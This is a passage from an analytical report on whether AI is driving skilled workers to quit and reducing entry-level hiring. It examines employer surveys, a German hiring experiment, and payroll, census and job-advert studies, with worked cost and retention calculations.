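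EY's national figures are less reliable. Its British office reported that heavily trained staff were 59% more likely to leave, and attributed this to outside offers outpacing internal promotions. The British sample was 800 employees, so if 12% were heavily trained, the comparison depends on about a hundred people. EY's Singapore office gave figures of 55% for Singapore, where 12% of the sample would be 24 people, and 45% globally. The 45% contradicts EY's global announcement. It may be the likelihood of leaving rather than the increase in it, since a 29% likelihood raised by 55% is 45%.

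Poor AI tools are another possible reason to leave. Gartner (2026) found that 88% of employees whose employer provides AI also use personal AI tools for work, often to save time. Those who use both are 1.7 times as likely to report saving a lot of time as those who use only the employer's. Gartner argues that this raises the risk of losing critical staff. Employees whose personal tools are better than those at work may conclude that their employer is behind. But using personal tools is so common that it doesn't help employers much in predicting who will resign.

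Some people leave because they dislike what AI has done to their job. Hale (2026), in *A growing number of scientists, engineers and tech workers have seen colleagues leave*, reports that more of these workers have watched colleagues go after AI changed their work "beyond recognition". These reports describe actual departures, which most surveys don't, but ten people in an office may all report the same one. Colleagues may also be wrong about why someone resigned. And a scientist who leaves because she no longer recognises her work may not want a raise for using more AI.

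### Intentions, predictions and actual moves

Gartner predicts that by 2027 half of the enterprises without a comprehensive AI strategy for their people will lose their top AI talent to competitors that do more to help staff use the tools. It published the prediction in May 2026 alongside a first-quarter survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries. It also cited a December 2025 survey in which 27% of 197 executives and senior business leaders said they had a comprehensive AI strategy.

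Neither survey counted people leaving. The prediction is also hard to check, because Gartner doesn't say how many people an enterprise has to lose or define top talent. Most large employers lose at least one good AI user to a competitor each year, with or without a strategy. Gartner sells advice on these strategies, which is a reason to read the prediction as a consultant's opinion.

Betterworks, which sells software for managing staff performance, claims that nearly 8 in 10 highly engaged employees who use AI daily or weekly are looking for other work, while 65% of less engaged employees plan to stay. This comparison doesn't separate engagement from AI use, so it can't show which of them is associated with wanting to leave. Weekly use is also a low threshold for calling someone a "superuser".

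People often say they will quit and then don't. The share of workers who told EY they intended to quit peaked at 43% during the wave of resignations after the pandemic. Azar and colleagues' results imply that before ChatGPT, about 16% of workers in American office-based industries left their employer in a typical year for any reason, including dismissal. The two sets of workers differ in country and industry, but the gap is wide enough that an employer shouldn't plan for 45% of its best-trained people to leave.

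Azar and colleagues also tracked actual moves up to June 2026. They counted a move as job-to-job if the person started another position within 90 days, and compared occupations with high and low AI exposure inside the same firm and year. After ChatGPT's release, the yearly rate of job-to-job moves in highly exposed occupations fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to less exposed ones, which is more than a quarter of the earlier rate. Moves into lasting non-employment didn't change detectably.

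This is at odds with the idea that AI-exposed staff are leaving in large numbers for competitors. The researchers attribute it to there being fewer good jobs elsewhere, which makes it safer for these workers to stay, or at least harder to leave. Other surveys also suggest that workers are cautious. McKinsey's *How AI is—and isn’t—changing the future of work* reports that the share of employees in their first year who intended to quit fell from 37% in 2023 to 32% in 2025.

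But workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI aren't necessarily skilled at using it. A highly exposed payroll department might have nine clerks who can't find another job and one who automated the monthly run and hears from a recruiter every week. The department's turnover would fall while its risk of losing that one person rose. Testing Zywave's claim properly would require tracking AI-capable and other workers in the same jobs and counting who left, for instance by combining the skills on their profiles with their later moves. The results so far are compatible with the claim for a minority of staff, but make it look doubtful that it applies to everyone who uses AI well.

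### When a raise pays for itself

Suppose it costs $60,000 to replace the office manager, including recruitment, training and the work that goes wrong in the meantime. Her employer considers paying her $5,000 more. The raise pays for itself within the year if

cut in the chance of leaving × $60,000 > $5,000

To pay for itself, the $5,000 raise has to cut a worker's chance of resigning by more than 5,000 ÷ 60,000, or 8.3 percentage points, for example from 30% to below 21.7%. Giving the raise to 12 people costs $60,000, so it has to prevent more than one resignation among them.

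Both numbers are invented, but Azar and colleagues provide a way to test whether a cut of that size is likely. They estimate that a 1% rise in pay lowers the chance of leaving by about 2.27% of its starting level. A $5,000 raise on $50,000 is 10%, so it would lower the chance by nearly 23% of its starting level. That makes the starting level decisive:

| Chance of leaving without the raise | Cut, in percentage points | Saving from a $5,000 raise |
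|---|---|---|
| 16% (average before ChatGPT) | 3.7 | $2,200 |
| 25% (55% above that average) | 5.7 | $3,400 |
| 45% (if stated intentions came true) | 10.2 | $6,100 |

The employer loses money by giving the raise to an average employee, even if AI training really makes people 55% more likely to leave. The raise breaks even if the employee's starting risk of leaving is about 37%, or if that risk is average and a replacement costs about $137,000, which is conceivable for a senior manager but not for most office staff.

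The 2.27 estimate is an average over several years and many occupations, and the researchers found that workers had become less sensitive to pay since ChatGPT's release. Their newer estimates range from 1.3 to 2.9, depending on how exposed the occupation is to AI. The break-even risk is 63% at 1.3 and 28% at 2.9, and even 28% is well above the average rate of leaving.

So a raise for everyone who is good with AI is probably a poor investment if its only purpose is to prevent resignations, but a raise for one person with a real offer can be a very good one. If the office manager has a 70% chance of accepting a job elsewhere and a $5,000 raise lowers it to 40%, the employer saves $18,000 on average. It is hard to know who has an offer, though, and an employer who pays only those who produce one encourages the rest to seek one. The employer also has to keep paying a permanent raise even if half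 the office can do the same things with AI two years later.

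## How employers choose between a junior hire and an AI tool

When a trainee resigns from an accounting firm, or the firm takes on more clients, a manager can hire another trainee or give the work to an AI tool. The third claim behind Zywave's warning is that managers tend to choose the tool. Most of the evidence comes from asking employers what they would do, have done or expect to do, and their answers depend heavily on the question.

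### The costs a manager compares

Suppose a trainee's pay, payroll taxes and benefits come to $65,000 a year. A senior accountant, whose time costs the firm $75 an hour, spends four hours a week supervising her. An AI tool that could do the same work costs $6,000 a year, but the senior accountant would need ten hours a week to check its output. Over 50 working weeks:

cost of the trainee = $65,000 pay + $15,000 supervision = $80,000

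cost of the tool = $6,000 fees + $37,500 checking = $43,500

In this example, checking the tool's work costs far more than the fees, but the tool stays cheaper than a junior hire until checking takes almost 20 hours a week. A senior accountant can quickly compare a list of payments with a bank statement, but to check advice on how a client should sell a business, she may have to work out the answer herself. The tool's advantage therefore shrinks as the work requires more judgement.

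The costs of hiring and of using AI are both changing. British businesses have complained that increases in employers' national insurance and the minimum wage make hiring more expensive (The London Economic, 2026). *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that one in five respondents' organisations had limited their use of AI because of its operating costs (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text. The price per token has fallen, but the number of tokens that companies use has risen faster.

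The calculation leaves out what the trainee may become. Gartner (2026) warns that companies without entry-level roles often have to pay a premium for experienced people from outside. Suppose that an outside manager costs the firm $100,000 more than a promoted one, including recruitment fees, higher pay and the time needed to learn the clients. If one trainee in five becomes a manager after eight years, and the firm discounts future money by 8% a year, each trainee's expected saving is worth

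0.2 × $100,000 ÷ 1.08⁸ ≈ $10,800

That is less than a third of the $36,500 difference between the trainee and the tool. On these invented figures, the manager should choose the tool even if the trainee costs more than the tool for one year and is worth what she costs after that. The trainee would be the better choice if an outside manager cost about $338,000 more than a promoted one, so the case for her depends on how scarce experienced people become.

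Even the $10,800 probably won't appear in the department's budget, because the budget covers one year and the saving arrives in eight. The saving may also benefit another department, and the trainee or the manager who hired her may leave before then. In *Human by Design* (2026), the British Standards Institution (BSI), Britain's national standards body, asks how employers can plan for the long term when investors or customers may expect savings now. Some managers are also under pressure to choose AI regardless of the financial comparison. In the survey for *Human by Design*, 41% of business leaders felt pressure from senior leadership to adopt AI, according to *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent* (Martins, 2026).

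### An experiment with German managers

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) tested whether the choice between a junior hire and an AI tool depends on the type of work. The data came from a quarterly survey that ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, mails to the heads of German companies. Between June and August 2026, 1,435 firms with at least five employees answered, 768 of them in the information economy, which includes software companies, media agencies and tax consultants, and 667 in manufacturing. The median firm had 38 employees. In an earlier round of the survey, 73% of respondents were chief executives or board members, so most of the answers probably came from people with a say in hiring.

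The researchers asked every respondent to imagine a long-term need for extra capacity in tasks that entry-level employees typically do. They randomly assigned each firm one of two descriptions of those tasks. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). They also rated how important it would be for a person to review the AI's results.

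| | Standardised tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 730 | 705 |
| Description | Standardised and clearly structured | Requiring professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving |
| Examples | Maintaining data, simple research, recurring customer enquiries | Interpreting information, tailored recommendations, harder customer enquiries |
| Average willingness to use AI instead of a junior | 3.21 | About 2.7 |
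| Average importance of human review | 4.32 | About 4.5 |

Complex tasks reduced managers' willingness to use AI by 0.54 points compared with standardised tasks, after adjustment for differences such as firm size, sector and existing AI use. On average, managers leaned slightly towards the AI tool for standardised tasks, but their willingness fell to just below the middle of the scale for complex ones.

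Both descriptions referred to entry-level work, so the difference must come from the tasks, not the junior label. This supports the explanation that AI competes with juniors because they do a lot of simple work. Rost and Stephany argue that if managers wanted fewer juniors only because AI made each of them more productive, the complexity of the tasks shouldn't matter.

Existing AI use mattered about as much as task complexity. The survey listed six categories of AI application, and willingness to choose AI was 0.26 points higher for each additional category a firm used. A firm that used two more categories than a similar firm was about as willing to use AI for complex tasks as the other was for standardised ones. The link may exist because AI enthusiasts are quicker both to buy the tools and to say they would use them instead of a junior. But if experience with the tools makes managers more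 willing to choose AI, complex work will protect fewer junior jobs as AI spreads.

Task complexity raised the importance score for human review by only 0.15 points, partly because the score for standardised tasks was already close to the maximum. Managers who choose the AI tool evidently expect to pay for human review as well, and they will need people who know enough to do it.

Before they read the scenario, respondents also said how they expected the availability of AI to affect their firm's hiring over the next two years:

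| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect to increase hiring of experienced people, who could supervise the AI, but more managers expected a decrease than an increase for both experienced and junior staff. The gap was wider for juniors. A firm that replaces its trainees with AI may therefore not be planning to increase its hiring of experienced staff. These percentages are shares of firms, not jobs, so a few firms with large increases could outweigh many with small cuts.

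Business conditions affected the answers too. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and which expected it to fall again, 41.9% thought AI would reduce their junior hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Struggling firms may have more reason to save money with AI, or they may be blaming AI for some cuts that weak sales would cause anyway.

Rost and Stephany also asked how important entry-level employees were for developing future skilled workers and managers. They had planned to ask this before the scenario but moved it afterwards, because they worried that asking it first would make respondents think about the long term. If they were right, a reminder of the long term might change some managers' decisions.

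The scenario didn't mention wages, software fees or the quality of applicants, and respondents may have had quite different AI tools in mind. The experiment is good evidence about which tasks managers would rather give to AI, but it can't show how many fewer juniors they will hire.

### What employers say they have cut

The figures that HRD added to its story on Zywave come from BSI's *Study sounds alarm on Gen Z job prospects thanks to AI* (2025). In a poll of more than 850 business leaders in seven countries, 39% said that efficiencies from AI doing research, admin and briefing tasks had already reduced or cut entry-level roles, and 43% expected such cuts in the next year. The two percentages can't be added, because a firm that has already cut junior roles may expect to cut more. The poll dates from August 2025, a year before Zywave published its outlook.

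Gartner announced in July 2026 that AI automation was reducing some entry-level hiring at nearly a quarter of organisations. It had surveyed 110 heads of HR in the last quarter of 2025. About 24 of them (22%) said that at least one business leader in their organisation had stopped hiring for entry-level roles because of AI. Even if the 110 were a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

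The words "at least one" also make a large company more likely to answer yes. Suppose each team head has a 5% chance of having stopped junior hiring because of AI. A company with one team would have a 5% chance of answering yes, and a company with 20 teams would have a 64% chance, even though both had cut junior hiring at the same rate. This may explain part of the difference between large and small employers in other surveys, such as BSI's 2025 poll, in which half of large firms had cut junior roles, compared with 30% of small and medium-sized ones.

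The Work Foundation, a research institute at Lancaster University, commissioned a British survey of 1,001 senior business leaders in May 2026. According to its *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis*, 43% said they had invested in AI or automation that had reduced entry-level roles, but only 36% said they had reduced entry-level jobs for young people in the past 12 months for any reason. The question about AI had no time limit and wasn't restricted to people aged 16 to 24, which could account for the higher figure. Some respondents may also have agreed with the statement about AI because it sounded plausible.

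The Open University, by contrast, first asked employers whether they had cut early-career recruitment, then asked those who had why. Learning News reported that 19% had cut it, and that 42% of those said AI and automation were a factor. That is 8% of all employers surveyed, less than a fifth of the Work Foundation's figure. The surveys differ in other ways, but asking about cuts first gives employers less opportunity to blame AI for cuts they didn't make.

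### What employers expect

The highest figure, 99%, comes from the Mercer survey that Zywave cites. Nearly 12,000 people took part in September and October 2025, but the 99% refers only to the senior executives, who numbered 825 according to Madhyamam Online's *99% of CEOs expect AI to cause job cuts within two years*. *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), published by Mercer's parent company, Marsh, reports that they expected AI to lead to "at least some headcount reduction" within two years, so the 99% would include an executive who expected to lose one post out of 10,000.

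Tom's Hardware's *Survey reveals that 99% of CEOs now expect AI-driven layoffs* describes the finding as layoffs, but a headcount reduction also includes posts left unfilled, and the survey question wasn't specifically about juniors. Mercer's *Investors say companies combining human and AI capabilities gain a competitive advantage* (2026) reports that 65% of the same executives expected AI to lead to redeploying or reskilling 11% to 30% of their workforce.

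HR leaders in the United States, Britain and India were much more optimistic in a survey for the technology services company Cognizant and the education company Pearson. *Entry-level roles set to evolve and expand in AI era* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to create entirely new entry-level roles, and 85% still considered entry-level roles essential. These answers are compatible with large cuts, because a company that creates one junior post for checking AI output and abolishes ten for data entry has created a new role but has nine fewer jobs for beginners.

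| Survey | When | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | August 2025 | More than 850 business leaders in seven countries | 39% said AI had reduced or cut entry-level roles, and 43% expected this within a year |
| Mercer | September–October 2025 | 825 senior executives | 99% expected at least some reduction in headcount within two years |
| Gartner | Last quarter of 2025 | 110 heads of HR | 22% said at least one leader had stopped entry-level hiring because of AI |
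| Work Foundation | May 2026 | 1,001 British business leaders | 43% said AI or automation had reduced entry-level roles |
| Cognizant and Pearson, reported by Tilo | Published June 2026 | HR leaders in three countries | 94% expected AI to create new entry-level roles |

The respondents' jobs probably explain some of the differences. Executives are responsible for the total wage bill, whereas HR leaders usually run the graduate schemes and have reason to believe in them. In Mercer's survey, 63% of senior executives and 46% of HR leaders thought that redesigning work for AI would give the best return of any investment in people (*As organizations race to adopt AI in 2026*, 2026). HR leaders may also be unaware of some cuts, because a department head who gives work to an AI tool may never ask them to advertise a job.

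Sponsors choose the survey questions and which percentage goes in the headline, and most of them sell something that their results make more attractive. Mercer advises companies on redesigning work, which its press releases recommend. Pearson sells training, and 60% of the HR leaders in its survey said their company's training couldn't keep up with AI. BSI, like Gartner, sells advice to employers.

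A survey can show fairly well what managers believe and which kinds of employer report cuts. It is much worse at measuring AI's effect on jobs, because respondents have to guess how many juniors their firm would have hired without it. The Work Foundation's *First steps* advises against attributing the recent weakness in hiring to AI alone. Another reason for caution is that British entry-level hiring was falling broadly in line with the wider market in April 2026, according to LinkedIn data in *Entry-level hiring in the UK*, a report by LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit.

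Employers have so far overestimated how often AI would reduce their workforces. Tinkoff and colleagues compared McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's total workforce over the following year, but in the second only 14% reported that it had. The researchers found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in the sample doesn't explain it.

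Respondents nevertheless became more confident, and 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. In Deloitte's October 2026 survey of British finance chiefs, 52% expected AI to reduce headcount, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026). If these forecasts are as exaggerated as those of 2025, the actual shares will be about 17% and 23%. They may be higher, though, because AI tools have improved so much since 2025.

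## What has happened to entry-level hiring

Payrolls, government employment records and job adverts are better evidence than employer surveys of how much entry-level hiring has fallen. Economists have used all three to test whether it has fallen and whether AI is a cause. Most find that young people's prospects have worsened in the jobs most exposed to AI, but they disagree about how much and whether AI is the reason.

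Much of the argument is about a study that three Stanford economists first published in August 2025. A year later, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extended the data to June 2026 and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs.

### Where the 19% comes from

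ADP runs payroll for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. The economists used a sample of firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026, because a firm that switched payroll providers would otherwise appear to have dismissed all its staff. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It overrepresents large firms and manufacturers, and includes very few firms with under ten employees.

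Brynjolfsson and colleagues took their AI exposure scores from an earlier study, in which GPT-4 rated the tasks of each occupation. They used the scores to split the occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main results every month, software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group and stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

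The headline figure compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three. For every 100 such workers in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, there were about 89 in the exposed occupations by June 2026 and about 110 in the rest:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19%

If there were 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 890, and there would have been 1,100 if their numbers had grown like those of their peers. The gap of about a fifth is therefore 210 jobs, made up of a fall of 110 and growth of 100 that didn't happen, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these workers were dismissed.

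The comparison can also exaggerate the harm to young people as a group. About 57 of every 100 workers of this age in the sample started out in exposed occupations. If three people who would have become programmers become home health aides instead, exposed employment falls from 57 to 54 and other employment rises from 43 to 46. The same calculation then gives a gap of 11%, although everybody still has a job. Something similar may have happened on a larger scale, since total employment at 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, with growth in the less exposed occupations making up for most of the loss.

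Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Total employment grew by about 6% in the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, it grew by about 10%. The youngest workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

The gap has also widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The 13% figure that many people remember from the first version of the study came from a statistical model with more controls, so comparing it with 19% overstates the change.

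The decline may be spreading to slightly older workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*, reports that employment of workers aged 31 to 34 in highly exposed jobs fell by 1.7% in the year to April 2026, while employment of those aged 35 to 40 rose by 2%. If this continues, it matters for Zywave's warning, because many employers choose first-time managers from people in their early thirties.

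### Fewer hires and automating use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came from hiring rather than departures. Departures have become rarer since 2022 at every age and level of exposure, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

Suppose a firm has 100 juniors, loses 30 a year and hires 30. If only 27 leave the next year but the firm hires 22, it ends the year with 95 juniors without having dismissed anyone. The reduction instead affects applicants, because the firm hires eight fewer of them than the year before.

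The type of AI use also matters. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes an index of the work tasks people use Claude for and whether they hand each task over or work on it with Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the index to measure automating and complementary use in each occupation. They estimated how employment changed with each kind of use, holding the other kind and overall use constant.

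Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10% lower in occupations where the use of AI to automate work was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4% for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those 41 and older. The use of AI to complement workers had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but was associated with about 2% higher employment growth among workers in their forties.

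This is probably the study's best evidence that AI is involved. There is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates or a bad year for technology companies would hurt young office workers most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, though either could easily hurt young office workers in general. The index is limited because it covers the customers of one AI company, who may use AI differently from other people in the same occupation.

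Base pay has barely changed. Among young new hires, the researchers found no obvious link between AI exposure and starting pay. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay fell in exposed occupations, but they relied on estimates, while ADP's figures come from employers' payrolls. However, ADP's measure leaves out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

### Other explanations for the gap

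In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as patterns and say that the data can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. Critics have proposed several other causes, and the researchers tested most of them by comparing occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in some other respect.

The table gives the resulting gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. The figures are in percentage points and cover November 2022 to June 2026.

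| Adjustment | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

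Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the gap, although rates are a plausible explanation because they began to rise in the United States in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Occupations that suffer most from high rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the measure of rate sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies and banks.

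Remote work could hurt juniors if employers find them harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that remote work explained little of the gap. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls, found that it explained much of the link between AI exposure and falling junior employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible with ADP's data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, and neither source is clearly better. Profiles cover more employers, but people may update them late or overstate their jobs.

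The most serious objection is that differences in education may explain much of the gap. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls by half in one sample and by more than two thirds in the other. Three of the four estimates with this adjustment are too imprecise to rule out there being no gap, and the fourth barely meets a lenient standard of statistical significance.

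Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, so employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI. But AI may also hurt graduates because it is good at what they learned at university. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the two ends of a range, roughly 9 to 18 points in their preferred sample.

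Even among occupations with few graduates, those most exposed to AI shrank while the least exposed grew, and the difference was visible for workers up to the age of 30. Weaker university graduates can't be the main reason for the difference in these occupations.

Another objection is that exposed jobs were already losing ground before ChatGPT, which is true. Between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed, probably because people could do more of those jobs from home during lockdowns. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain, and this was complete by about November 2022. The other 17 have taken them well below where they started, so the end of the pandemic boom can't explain the later decline, though AI isn't necessarily the cause.

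### Firm-level controls and national surveys

The estimates became less stable when the researchers compared exposed and less exposed young workers within the same firm and month. This comparison controls for events that affect hiring across a whole firm. For example, if a bank froze all hiring after losing money on loans, the freeze would add to the gap even if the bank used no AI, because most of its jobs are exposed to AI.

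In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that with this control the decline became significant only in 2024. They accepted that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. The later start fits the AI explanation better, since the chatbots of late 2022 couldn't do much of a junior employee's job.

By August the researchers had improved how they match ADP's job titles to occupations, and the estimates with firm controls were sensitive to the change. Those estimates still point to a decline, but their precision depends on which firms are included. The researchers now use the simple 19% gap as their headline figure because it needs no modelling choices. That is reasonable for a description, but the 19% figure does less to rule out other causes than the figure people quoted in 2025.

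National surveys show a much smaller gap. The American Community Survey is a large annual government survey of households, and its latest figures allow a comparison of 2022 with 2024:

| Sector | Gap in ADP's data (points) | Gap in the American Community Survey (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

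The survey's overall gap could easily be zero, given the margin of error. Part of the difference from ADP's figure may come from a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which affects how it weights the answers. Without the weights the gap is 4.7 points, still far smaller than ADP's. The two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services, so an accounting firm or an insurer can take the ADP results fairly seriously. A hospital or a school district has little reason to apply them to its own hiring.

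In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also found a modest effect. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of around 100,000 people. The share of people aged 20 to 24 working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. This age group is about 9% of the labour force, so even if everyone affected had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points.

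They too found that layoffs weren't the cause. Instead, the chance that someone entering the labour force would find a job in an exposed occupation within the first month fell by more than 3 percentage points after November 2023. This is a useful check on the ADP result because it comes from tracking people rather than firms.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used employment records that link workers to their employers and cover far more workers than a survey. It grouped the records by industry and state. In the most AI-exposed fifth of these groups, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12%, after statistical adjustment, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries held steady. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring.

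The hiring rate, which is the number of hires divided by the number of employees, had largely recovered by early 2025. This is mostly not good news, because the rate can recover when the workforce shrinks, even if employers hire fewer people than before. If an industry had 100 young workers and hired 30 a year, and now has 88 and hires 26, its rate is back to about 30% even though it hires four fewer people a year.

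Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment, or about 3 of the 12 points. The drop in hiring as soon as ChatGPT appeared is harder to interpret, because few employers can have reorganised junior work around a chatbot within a few months. Either they held back on hiring in anticipation, or something else hit these industries at the same time.

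Some economists mainly blame weak hiring overall. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* concludes that the business cycle matters most for young people, and that growing demand for AI skills explains a smaller but meaningful share of their recent troubles. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, and argues that AI is therefore unlikely to be driving the weakness. However, AI also threatens some jobs that don't require a degree, which weakens this argument. Customer service work often needs no degree, and it is among the occupations where young workers have lost the most ground.

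### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

If AI caused the decline, firms that use it should have cut junior hiring more than similar firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 AI-exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks, and linked the answers to official monthly records of jobs, hours and earnings.

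Denmark had the same decline in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots didn't reduce their hiring of young workers any more than other workplaces did. The same was true of employers that also provided their own chatbots and training, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest differences.

The Danish result is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline up to 2024, but it has limits. About 40% of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had still used them at work, so the comparison group included many users. Employers might also stop hiring juniors before adopting AI because they expect it to do that work soon. The records end in December 2024, and the decline in the ADP data, after controlling for firm, only became noticeable that year. Autonomous agents have become common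 since then, so the Danish result may already be out of date.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger reached a different conclusion using American résumés and job adverts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite their work as evidence that fewer people are entering junior roles. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger inferred which firms had adopted AI from adverts asking for generative AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such adverts measure ordinary chatbot use. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may be planning a much bigger reorganisation than one that pays for a few Copilot licences, so the two pairs of researchers may have studied different kinds of adopter.

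In a third comparison, by contrast, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after adoption at the firms that spent the most on AI. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes the study, in which the financial software company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs examined more than 21,000 American firms from 2021 to 2026. Humlum cites this growth as a reason to doubt that AI reduces junior hiring. But fast-growing firms have more money for both software and staff, and a start-up that doubles its sales may hire more juniors while needing fewer of them for each customer.

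Juniors could also lose their jobs to AI at some firms while it creates other jobs elsewhere. Makridis and Johnston, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describe their study of government data covering over 95% of American employers from 2017 to 2024. They compared industries in different states by how exposed they were to AI before the pandemic. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with about 10% more output and 3.9% more employment by 2024. The employment gains came where AI assists workers, and they found no significant effect where AI can work alone.

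These results are compatible with a large fall in junior jobs. An industry with 1,000 employees, including 50 juniors whose work AI can do, could lose 10 of those juniors and add 49 people in other roles. Its total employment would grow by 3.9%, while the number of those juniors would fall by a fifth.

The timing of the gains in this study is suspicious, though, because they began in 2021, a year or more before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to earlier tools such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but Copilot wasn't released until June of that year, and then only as a technical preview. The same pandemic boom that complicates the ADP study probably lifted exposed industries in 2021, and some of the later growth may be left over from it.

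In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Dallas Fed economist Davis is less optimistic about jobs. Employment in the 10% of American industries most exposed to AI fell by 1% between late 2022 and early 2026, while total employment rose by about 2.5%. Wages in those industries rose slightly faster than average. Davis found that greater AI exposure was associated with faster wage growth in occupations where experience pays unusually well and slower growth where it pays little. Employers seem to be losing interest in newcomers to AI-exposed occupations, but not in the occupations as a whole.

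### Fewer junior adverts and higher requirements

The Harvard study behind Zywave's figures compared job adverts across occupations. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) compared junior and senior adverts for software development jobs only. They counted adverts asking for up to three years' experience as junior and those asking for four or more as senior.

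In the year after ChatGPT's release, adverts for junior developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to those for senior developers. A general slump in technology should affect both groups, since they work in the same industry and often for the same companies, but it might affect juniors more. To check this, the researchers looked at other computer and mathematical jobs, where junior adverts also fell relative to senior ones, but by less. They found no clear change among mechanical engineers, whose work is less exposed to AI.

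The average experience employers required also rose, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later, almost entirely because they raised the requirement for jobs with the same title. An employer that would once have accepted a software engineer with three years' experience might now ask for four.

The 14% in the main estimate can't be read as a count of lost jobs, because raising the experience requirement in existing adverts can also produce a fall. Suppose there are 1,000 junior and 1,000 senior adverts, and employers raise the requirement in 75 of the junior ones from three years to four. There are now 925 junior and 1,075 senior adverts, so junior adverts have fallen by 14% relative to senior ones, although employers are advertising exactly as many jobs. Westby and colleagues consider this rewriting part of their finding, and it affects a new graduate in much the same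 way as a cut in junior jobs.

Junior software adverts declined even among those that asked for AI or machine learning skills. Between October 2022 and October 2024, these fell from 1,915 to 1,029 a month, while senior adverts asking for the same skills fell only from 4,338 to 3,934. The relative decline in junior adverts was also larger at the biggest employers, which may partly explain why the ADP sample, with its many large firms, has a wider gap than national surveys.

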